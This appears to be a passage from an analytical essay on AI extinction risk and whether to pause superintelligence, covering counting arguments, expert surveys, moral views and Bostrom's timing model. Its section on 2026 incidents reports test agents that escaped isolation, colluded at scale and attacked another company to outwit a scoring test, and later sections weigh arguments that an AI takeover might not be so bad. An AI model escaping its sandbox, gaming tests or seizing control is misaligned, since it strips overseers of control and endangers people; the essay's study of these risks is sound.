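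### Whether bad outcomes are likelier because there are more of them

One argument that doom is probable is that the future could go badly in many more ways than it could go well. According to this argument, most possible goals for an AI are unrelated to human welfare, so an AI's actual goals will probably be unrelated to it too.

Even if most of the goals an AI could end up with are bad for people, it doesn't follow that a bad goal is likely. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, of which 10 are good for people and 990 are bad. If training picked one at random, the chance of a good goal would be 1%. With the same 1,000 goals, if training made each good goal 1,000 times as likely as each bad one, the chance would be 10,000/10,990, or about 91%. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Someone could count only two outcomes, "good" and "bad", but nobody concludes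 from this that each has a probability of 50%.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a sharper objection in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The great majority of rules that fit a neural network's training examples give wrong answers on new examples. If we judged only by counting rules, we would expect neural networks never to work outside their training data. They do work, because training strongly favours some rules over others.

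To rescue the argument, its supporters have to show that training tends to leave several goals possible, because the intended goal and various unintended ones earn the same score, and that it has no strong tendency to settle on the intended one. They also have to show that a small error in the goal would still lead to disaster once a superintelligence acted on it, and that people would fail to notice and correct the error in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for all four claims, so their case does not rest on counting alone. But each claim could be false, and the sweetener example supports only the first two.

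A more modest version of the counting argument is sound. If six kinds of disaster each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. This version requires an estimate for each disaster, and it overstates the total if most of them share a cause, such as a reckless race between companies.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

The best recent evidence about what training leads AIs to do comes from accidents. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn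 how the test calculated scores and to outwit it. The OpenAI researchers who ran the test did not know this was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

This fits the claim that training can produce a goal slightly different from the intended one. OpenAI wanted agents that could solve the test, and it got many that would break into another company for a score. The agents also worked together on a scale that nobody had authorised. This shows that AI can do such things without a malicious user.

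The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of the case for doom. Trying to outwit a test is far less extreme than trying to take over the world, although Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a more capable system might take over the world for equally trivial reasons. The agents' behaviour also recognisably came from their training rather than from a random draw among all possible goals, which is some evidence against arguments that simply count possible goals. And companies can still shut such agents off, as Broad and Metz note, so nobody has yet seen people contend with an AI that could prevent this.

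Both camps could have predicted what happened. Pessimists expect unintended goals to appear before superintelligence arrives, while optimists expect failures to start small enough for engineers to fix. The evidence will favour the optimists if developers fix this kind of behaviour and it stays fixed in more capable models, and the pessimists if it keeps returning in forms that are harder to notice.

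### What researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest regular survey. Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The group published the latest round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the progress and all of the incidents that now dominate the debate.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes how AI Impacts ran its survey. The group wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of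 the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median doubled in a year, from 5% in 2023, but the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The 2023 answers also varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

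Most researchers expect AI to do more good than harm, but many of them also think it could end in disaster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outdoes people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, while 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A more recent poll had similar results, though it is too small to rely on. Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a fairly or very good effect on humanity in the long run, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The last figure is the share of researchers who expected that outcome, not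 the probability they gave it.

People who see a serious risk do not all want to slow down. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of respondents were most optimistic about a future with faster progress, 29% preferred the current speed and 34% preferred slower progress. Support for much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%.

Critics doubt that such surveys measure much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the wording of the extinction question inflates extreme risks. Portfolio reports that when other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. A coder who read thousands of researchers' free-text answers for Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* likewise found their worries "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than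 talk of extinction suggests. But researchers can take the risk of extinction seriously and still worry more about other problems, so these answers don't show whether they think its probability is 1% or 10%.

The low response rate is a bigger problem, since worried researchers may be more likely to reply, or perhaps more likely to avoid the subject. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. Expertise in building AI also may not help much with predicting its effects on society.

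### What forecasters and insiders estimate

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median superforecaster gave AI about a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so it is unclear how well they can predict events as far off as 2100. They also underestimated AI progress in the same tournament, giving only about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems did that year.

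People who work on AI safety inside the companies tend to give much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives no number but sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

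These people know the newest models better than almost anyone, but they are not a random sample. Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, which says it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take a job in AI safety.

| Who | Event | Time limit or condition | Estimate |
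|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median about 0.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within ten years | More than 10% |
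| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

AI models' estimates are not an independent check on these numbers. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of cases, so the estimates probably repeat what people have already written. Because the estimates are so close together, they make opinion look more settled than it is.

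### Why the numbers spread so widely

The estimates differ partly because the questions did. A permanent loss of power without extinction would count for AI Impacts but not for Hubinger. Wider definitions of disaster give higher figures still. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. But a catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts still put five of the risks above 10%, including the concentration of power.

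Journalists are sometimes inconsistent about the period a forecast covers. The Los Angeles Times quotes Hubinger's figure for "the next decade", but the summary above the article applies it to "this decade", which has only about four years left. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance would mean about 1% a year over ten years, but about 2.6% a year over four.

Small changes in how a question is worded can have large effects on forecasts. In 2023, researchers' median date for machines that outdo people at every task was 69 years earlier than their median date for the automation of every occupation, though the two events sound almost the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this as a framing effect. In December 2024 the medians were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. If wording affects answers about dates this much, answers about extinction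 deserve at least as much suspicion.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers AI Impacts surveyed and gave a mean of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend and partly to wording that asked about "unimpeded" development. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey for *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security professionals surveyed said the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, supported that survey.

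People would still disagree even if they all answered the same question. They differ over whether training will produce the intended goals, how suddenly capabilities will jump, and whether governments will react in time. If a bad outcome requires three failures, someone who gives each an 80% chance gets a total of about 51%, while someone who gives each a 20% chance gets 0.8%. Careful people can therefore reach answers that differ by a factor of more than 60. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so we can't check their estimates against past cases.

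Using any of these numbers directly to decide on a pause would be a mistake. Most of them already allow for the chance that governments regulate AI or that nobody builds superintelligence, so the risk from launching it soon could be higher. For example, if someone puts the overall risk at 18%, thinks all of it comes from superintelligence, and gives a 60% chance that anyone builds it, then the probability of catastrophe if it is built is 30%.

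## Whose interests count in ranking the outcomes

Four people could agree on the facts about superintelligence and still easily disagree about whether to pause before building it. They might all think that launching it today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a ten-year pause would cut this to 5%. One has a mother with incurable cancer and thinks of the people who would die during those ten years. Another thinks of everyone who will never be born if humanity dies out. A third is concerned about what would happen to the AI systems, and a fourth cares most about preventing extreme suffering. More research on AI would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what is valuable.

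### People alive today

The person-affecting view judges outcomes by their effects on people who exist now. The main argument for it is that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. A woman who dies of cancer loses years she would have enjoyed, but when a couple decide not to have a child, nobody loses a life.

On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill about eight billion people. But ageing will kill nearly all of them if nobody finds a treatment, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for them either. The economist Chad Jones has pointed out that delay could make the present generation miss the treatments AI might bring. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the ethics of AI, thinks faster development is the sensible personal choice for people who put the risk of extinction below about 15%. He thinks delay makes sense for those who put it above about 50%, or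 who particularly dislike risk.

These thresholds suit a choice between launching superintelligence and never having it, but a pause is a choice between launching now and launching later. Someone might accept a 10% risk if the alternative were no treatment ever, yet still prefer to wait three years if that halved the risk. A healthy 25-year-old would almost certainly survive the wait, but many 90-year-olds would not, so two people who hold the person-affecting view can reasonably disagree about whether to pause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), people under 30 are more worried than those over 60 about the speed of AI. This fits the argument, though young people may be thinking more about jobs than about death.

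The person-affecting view has a serious problem with harm in the distant future. Suppose a policy made life a little better for everyone alive today but left the Earth uninhabitable in 200 years. A strict version of the view gives no reason to object, because the policy would harm nobody who exists now. Most people would find that monstrous. Defenders of the view could also count anyone who will be born whatever we decide, but that would include few people in the distant future. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nearly everyone born is someone who would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

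### Everyone who could ever live

The impersonal view judges outcomes by all the lives they contain, including lives that do not yet exist. Suppose humanity lasts another million years on Earth, with eight billion people alive at any time and an average lifespan of 80 years. That makes 100 trillion future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 10 billion of them in expectation, which is more than the number of people alive today. (Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" uses far larger numbers because it includes the settlement of space.)

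This ranking puts extinction, permanent dictatorship and the lock-in of mediocre values near the bottom, since each loses most of the future's potential value. A war that killed half of humanity would be much less bad if the survivors recovered. A long pause would be worthwhile even if it reduced risk only slightly, but a permanent ban could be almost as bad as extinction if the best futures require superintelligence.

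The impersonal view could require great sacrifices from people alive today, such as a dying patient giving up a cure for a one-in-ten-thousand improvement in the odds for people who may never exist. Small errors also matter enormously under this view. If a pause raised the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, perhaps by letting a more careless developer take the lead, the expected loss would be 10 billion lives. Nobody can estimate the effects of a pause that precisely. Someone who holds this view should therefore worry little about how long a pause lasts, but a lot about whether it makes the world safer at all.

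### Whether the lives of AI systems count

If AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, an impersonal view can't easily leave them out. Barnett uses this to attack the usual case for delay. He says its supporters treat AI like a giant asteroid that would destroy nearly all future value, so that even a small cut in the risk justifies years of waiting. An asteroid could leave nobody to build a civilisation, but AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity could build one themselves, perhaps across many galaxies, and it might be full of lives worth living. Utilitarians want as much welfare as possible, whoever has it, so by their standard an AI takeover may be much less bad than an asteroid strike.

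Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species rather than on utilitarian reasoning. He compares an AI takeover to the way each human generation dies and a new one takes its place. Some supporters of delay may say they care about the individuals who would die, not about the species. He replies that those individuals also need the medicines AI could bring. He grants that a utilitarian could support delay by arguing that the AIs would not be conscious, would cause immense suffering or would care less about welfare than humans do, but he says supporters of delay rarely give evidence for any of these claims.

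The comparison with generations is weak, because children don't normally kill their parents, and parents have a say in what their children value. *Why I am not a successionist* instead imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay favours a future for humanity's actual descendants, even if they spread more slowly and total welfare is lower. Someone who agrees can accept Barnett's description of their motive but deny that it is a prejudice, just as parents who save their own child first needn't believe that other children matter less. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* supports Barnett's view, and likens people who think the human species is all that matters to a hunter-gatherer tribe that thinks it is the whole world.

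When challenged, Barnett says that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be worth more or less than a human one, so neither assumption should be the default. But his argument against delay only works if the two have about the same expected value. If the AI civilisation's expected value were 90% of the human one's, a takeover would lose a tenth of the future's expected value, which on the impersonal view is far worse than a few years' delay. If it were 110%, a takeover would be an improvement. Someone who has no idea which is right should want to find out before doing something irreversible.

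To judge when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks whether it would be a "good successor", meaning that he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. He warns against confusing whether an AI deserves kindness with whether people should be happy with whatever it does. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still want to fill the universe with something worthless. Christiano finds it just as realistic to compare AIs to corporations as to think of them as humanity's children, as optimists do, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. He also fears that developers will be able to make AIs that seem to deserve sympathy whether they do or not.

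Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His example is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of the Earth, though he admits this is a hopeless way to build AI. Its members would come from much the same process as humans, so what they valued would probably be worth about as much as what humans value. He adds that the golden rule gives humans some reason to be generous to such a civilisation if they would want aliens to be generous to them in a similar position.

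Christiano says that, if forced to guess, he would put the value of what unaligned AIs do for their own ends at about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He adds that more thought could move this estimate to 0% or to more than 90%. At 25%, a 10% chance of an AI takeover is as bad as a 7.5% chance of an empty universe, which weakens the case for a pause by a quarter but doesn't defeat it. Christiano still strongly prefers aligned AI because it lets people keep thinking before they make a permanent choice.

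In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares deny favouring humans and say they care about minds in general, including minds nothing like ours. They think a rushed superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. It would more likely use up the resources that every other civilisation needs, including any alien ones it met. So they argue that backing off for now is best both for people alive today and for the non-human minds that people might one day create. They also don't want humanity to rule for ever with its present values, a future they call "outright dystopian".

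This is a good answer to the charge of speciesism, but it depends on their prediction of what a superintelligence would want. They support that prediction partly by saying that most possible minds don't value a variety of minds, which is weak evidence for the same reason other counting arguments are. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people dismiss AI futures because they picture a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that wants only to make more paperclips. An AI that learned from human writing is more likely to care about other minds than a random one, though nobody knows how much more. The claim that backing off is also best for people alive today holds only if the risk is high.

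Caring about AI welfare also raises doubts about human control. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten humanity. For example, developers might confine a system or rewrite its goals to keep people safe, but it would be wrong to do either to an innocent person. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He thinks this would be much better than keeping humans in control.

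A pause would give researchers time to work out which AI systems can be harmed, if any. But if it only stopped companies from developing more capable systems, they could still run billions of copies of the ones they already have. If those systems can suffer, they need legal protection in addition to a pause.

### Preventing the worst suffering

Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering. The main argument for them is that no amount of happiness for some people can make up for the torture of others. On these views, a future with vast numbers of tormented minds is by far the worst outcome. They also imply that painless extinction might be better than a rich and mostly happy civilisation that contained enough torment, and most people find this very hard to accept.

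In *Thoughts on AI pause*, the philosopher Vinding (2024) objects to how supporters of a pause divide the future into doom, where people lose control, and safety, where they keep it. He argues that anyone who wants to prevent extreme suffering has to compare how likely it is under AI control and under human control. Humans have a long record of moral failure, and competition can make people do cruel things that few of them want. He cites the writer Brian Tomasik, who puts only a 52% probability on human-controlled AGI leading to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI.

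An uncontrolled AI might create suffering out of indifference. If its worker programs worked better when they could feel pain, it would have no reason to spare them. Humans feel some empathy and might forbid this. But humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, and someone who hated an enemy could use superintelligence to hurt them in ways an indifferent AI would not. Tomasik's 52% figure means he can hardly tell which of the two futures is worse, but one could still be far worse than the other.

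Vinding says it is roughly as urgent to prevent horrific human-controlled futures as horrific AI-controlled ones. A dictator who controlled a superintelligence could cause suffering on the same scale as a superintelligence acting on its own. So although superintelligence could cause far more suffering than humans could without it, that isn't a convincing reason to treat AI-controlled futures as more urgent to prevent.

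Vinding doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but he thinks its effects are highly uncertain on almost any impartial view, that most of its supporters are too confident, and that other work probably does more to reduce future suffering. He would rather people worked directly on preventing the worst outcomes from AI. He argues that the value of a pause depends on what people do with the time. If they used it to outlaw cruelty to digital minds and keep sadists out of power, it could do a lot of good. If a pause only made humans more likely to stay in control, someone with a suffering-focused view would have little reason to support it.

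### Whether anyone may take the risk for everyone else

Even if a launch would do more good than harm on average, it may still be wrong for a few companies to proceed. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

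Consent can't mean that everyone has a veto, because then nobody could drive a car or fly a plane over a house. People put up with these risks because each one is tiny, nearly everyone shares the benefits, elected governments set the rules, and victims can claim compensation. A launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone would meet at most the condition about benefits, because the risk is far from tiny, companies would decide whether to take it, and nobody would be left to compensate if everyone died.

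Supporters of a fast launch can reply that people who die during a pause didn't agree to it either. Many philosophers think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, but a government that stops other people from developing a cure does more than fail to save. Since people could die either way, it seems fairer for the public to decide through its representatives than to leave the decision to companies or campaigners. But no legislature represents the whole world. American voters can't consent on behalf of people in Bangladesh, and no one can ask people who aren't born yet.

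The objection supports a pause until a legitimate body approves a launch, whatever the risk. But it would also allow a very dangerous launch if the public had knowingly chosen it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls come closest to showing what the public would agree to, although the answers vary with the question. Common Dreams reports a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress on the bill from Casar and Sanders. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covers a poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. Quinnipiac offered respondents four possible speeds of development, and the Egyptian news site Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full breakdown of the answers. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked only about the present pace.

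| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Published in September | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
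| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults | What US companies should do about powerful AI | 30% stop until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 14% keep the same pace, 5% go faster |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for stopping ranges from 30% to 68%, and the answer choices probably explain much of the gap. When people can choose a slowdown, many prefer it to a stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that most Americans in its own poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Data for Progress question combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% doesn't show how many people want each.

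Public opinion is clearer on superintelligence and human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 30 October that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans say AI is developing too fast. Majorities of both parties supported the bill in the Data for Progress poll.

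Many people also think the danger is real. In the Public First poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A pause on superintelligence would do less about people misusing AI, which was the greater worry for most respondents.

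These polls don't show that Americans would accept the drawbacks of a pause. Elbalad reports that 81% in the Quinnipiac poll put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate, but 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. Some might change their minds if they expected China to carry on, or if a pause delayed a treatment they needed. Pollsters could test this by asking how many years people would wait for a cure in return for a given cut in the risk of extinction. They would also need to ask people outside the United States, who would face the same risk.

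### Where the views agree

The four views come closest to agreement on a short pause that lowers the chance that AI will kill everyone and leave an empty universe. People who hold any of the first three views would support such a pause if it cut the risk enough, while people with suffering-focused views would first want to know what sort of future it made more likely. The four views differ much more on a long delay, a permanent ban and a future that belongs to flourishing AIs. The impersonal column in the table counts only humans and their descendants, to show what difference including AI systems makes.

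| Outcome | Person-affecting | Impersonal | Counting AI welfare | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and leaves an empty universe | Among the worst | Among the worst | Among the worst | Bad, but better than a future full of torment |
| AI kills everyone and builds a flourishing civilisation | Among the worst | Among the worst | Terrible for people alive today, but much of the future's value may survive | Depends on how much the AIs suffer |
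| A small group rules for ever | Very bad for most people alive today | Loses much of the future's value | Depends partly on how the rulers treat AIs | Possibly the worst, if the rulers are cruel |
| Digital minds suffer on a vast scale | Matters little unless it affects people alive today | Matters little unless the minds are humanity's descendants | Among the worst | The worst |
| A good future arrives ten years late | A serious loss, especially for the old and sick | A very small loss | A very small loss | A loss only if suffering continues in the meantime |
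| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | People alive today may miss the cures | Possibly a huge loss | Possibly a huge loss, including good AI lives | Possibly better than taking the risk |
| **Does a pause help?** | Yes, if the risk falls fast enough to make up for deaths during the wait | Yes, if it lowers the risk at all and eventually ends | Yes, if takeover would lose value or people use the time to protect AIs | Unclear, and depends on how people use the time |

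## How long a delay is worth

People who count only those alive today and people who count every future generation can use the same formula to decide how long a pause should last, but they put different numbers into it. Even if their other assumptions are the same, one group may want to wait ten years and the other forty.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates when people alive today should want superintelligence to be launched, judging only by their own interests. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding when to have risky surgery. The patient will probably survive any given day without it, but the small risks add up. Surgery could kill him or give him many more healthy years, and if he waits for a better surgeon, he may die first. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette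 because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%.

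The 97% comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, a launch would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below one third. The 150-year lifespan Amodei hopes for would give the average person roughly 120 more years, which would raise the limit to two thirds. A better life would also raise the limit. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from one third to two thirds.

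Like Barnett's thresholds, these limits apply to a choice between now and never, so they don't tell anyone how long to wait.

### When to stop waiting

Let m₀ be the hazard rate (a person's yearly chance of dying) before the launch, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened now, and k the rate per year at which safety progress reduces the remaining risk. After a successful launch a person can expect to live 1/m₁ more years, so launching now is worth (1 − p)/m₁ years.

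A person who waits has a chance m₀ per year of dying first and missing the launch, which is a loss of m₀(1 − p)/m₁. In return the risk falls by kp per year, which is worth kp/m₁, and the person lives through the year of waiting, which is worth 1. The best time to launch is when the gains equal the loss:

kp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

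p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Waiting raises life expectancy until the risk falls to p*, and lowers it after that. If the risk starts at p₀, the wait lasts ln(p₀/p*)/k years. Bostrom gets the same answer in his Appendix A by writing life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum. With no safety progress, k is zero and p* is 97%, as in the choice between launching now and never launching.

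For example, if m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400, k = 0.1 and the starting risk is 50%, then p* is about 19%, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall to that level. Life expectancy is 700 years with an immediate launch and about 900 with the delay, even though about a fifth of the people alive today would die during the delay. Nobody has measured k, and the 50% is just a round number.

The table gives Bostrom's results for other starting risks. He gets 9.4 years for this example because his risk falls by 10% each calendar year, equivalent to a continuous rate of about 10.5%. One entry, for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, has been corrected. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years, but a commenter on the paper noticed that the formula gives 31.4.

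| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

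Long waits make sense only when safety progress is fairly slow. If it is very fast, people soon get most of the benefit of waiting and can launch. If it is close to zero, they would die waiting while safety barely improved. With a starting risk of 50%, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about ten years.

The formula also gives the minimum rate at which the risk has to fall for any wait to be worthwhile. That rate is 2.4% a year if the risk starts at 50%, and about 20% a year if it starts at 10%, the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey. Someone who accepts that median and Bostrom's other numbers should therefore oppose even a short pause unless safety research is very productive.

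But the model greatly exaggerates how many people die in the first few years. A constant hazard rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million. The actual figure is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8%. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people will die towards the end of that period rather than at a steady rate throughout it. If we put 0.8% into the formula and keep everything else in the example, the wait grows from 9.5 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls to about 7%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the right wait is somewhere between 9.5 and 20 years. On the person-affecting view, this correction considerably strengthens the case for a pause.

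Individuals would also choose different dates. In the example, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait 13 years, while someone with 10 years left should want to wait less than a month. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from a launch. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as it should under many moral theories, the best date is earlier.

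### Counting the whole future

On the impersonal view, the deaths of individuals during a pause matter much less than the survival of humanity. The same formula works if m₀ is the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, permanently destroys civilisation. Suppose this chance is 0.1% a year and falls to zero after a successful launch. With k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50% as before, p* is about 1% and the wait is about 39 years. These numbers are also illustrative, since nobody knows the true hazard rate. The table compares three launch dates under both hazard rates.

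| Launch | Catastrophe probability at launch | Life expectancy of people alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9.5 years | 19% | About 900 years | 80% |
| After 39 years | 1% | About 545 years | 95% |

For people alive today, a 39-year wait is worse than an immediate launch, even though waiting makes the launch far safer, because more than 60% of them would die before it in the model. For humanity as a whole, the 39-year wait is by far the best of the three options. Bostrom's number for individual mortality is too high, as explained above, so the conflict between the interests of people alive today and those of humanity as a whole is milder than it appears in the table, but it still exists.

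Binder (2021) built a very simple model of this trade-off. According to Bostrom, the best time to end the delay in this model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The formula above gives the same result if safety means the chance of success. At a 1% risk, that chance grows by 0.1% of its current value each year, which equals the hazard rate in the example.

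Bostrom's best-known paper on delay, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), starts from the enormous number of lives that humanity could create with the resources of space. Every year of delay wastes some of those resources, which is a reason to develop technology quickly, but Bostrom showed that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. Suppose a civilisation could last a billion years. A year of delay wastes about a billionth of its potential, while one percentage point of catastrophe risk wastes a hundredth of it. Cutting the risk by one point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years.

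Nobody could safely wait that long, because other dangers would end civilisation first. On the impersonal view, these dangers limit a pause, and the loss of resources hardly matters. If the hazard rate were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the best wait would fall from 39 years to 17. If a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, the chance of a ban is a further hazard. If each year of a pause had a 0.5% chance of making it permanent, for instance, the best wait would be about 22 years.

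Bostrom's two papers give very different advice without contradicting each other, because the 2003 argument takes an impersonal view, which counts everyone who could ever live, and the 2026 one counts only people who already exist. He had planned to include the impersonal view in the newer paper but left it for later because the paper was getting too long.

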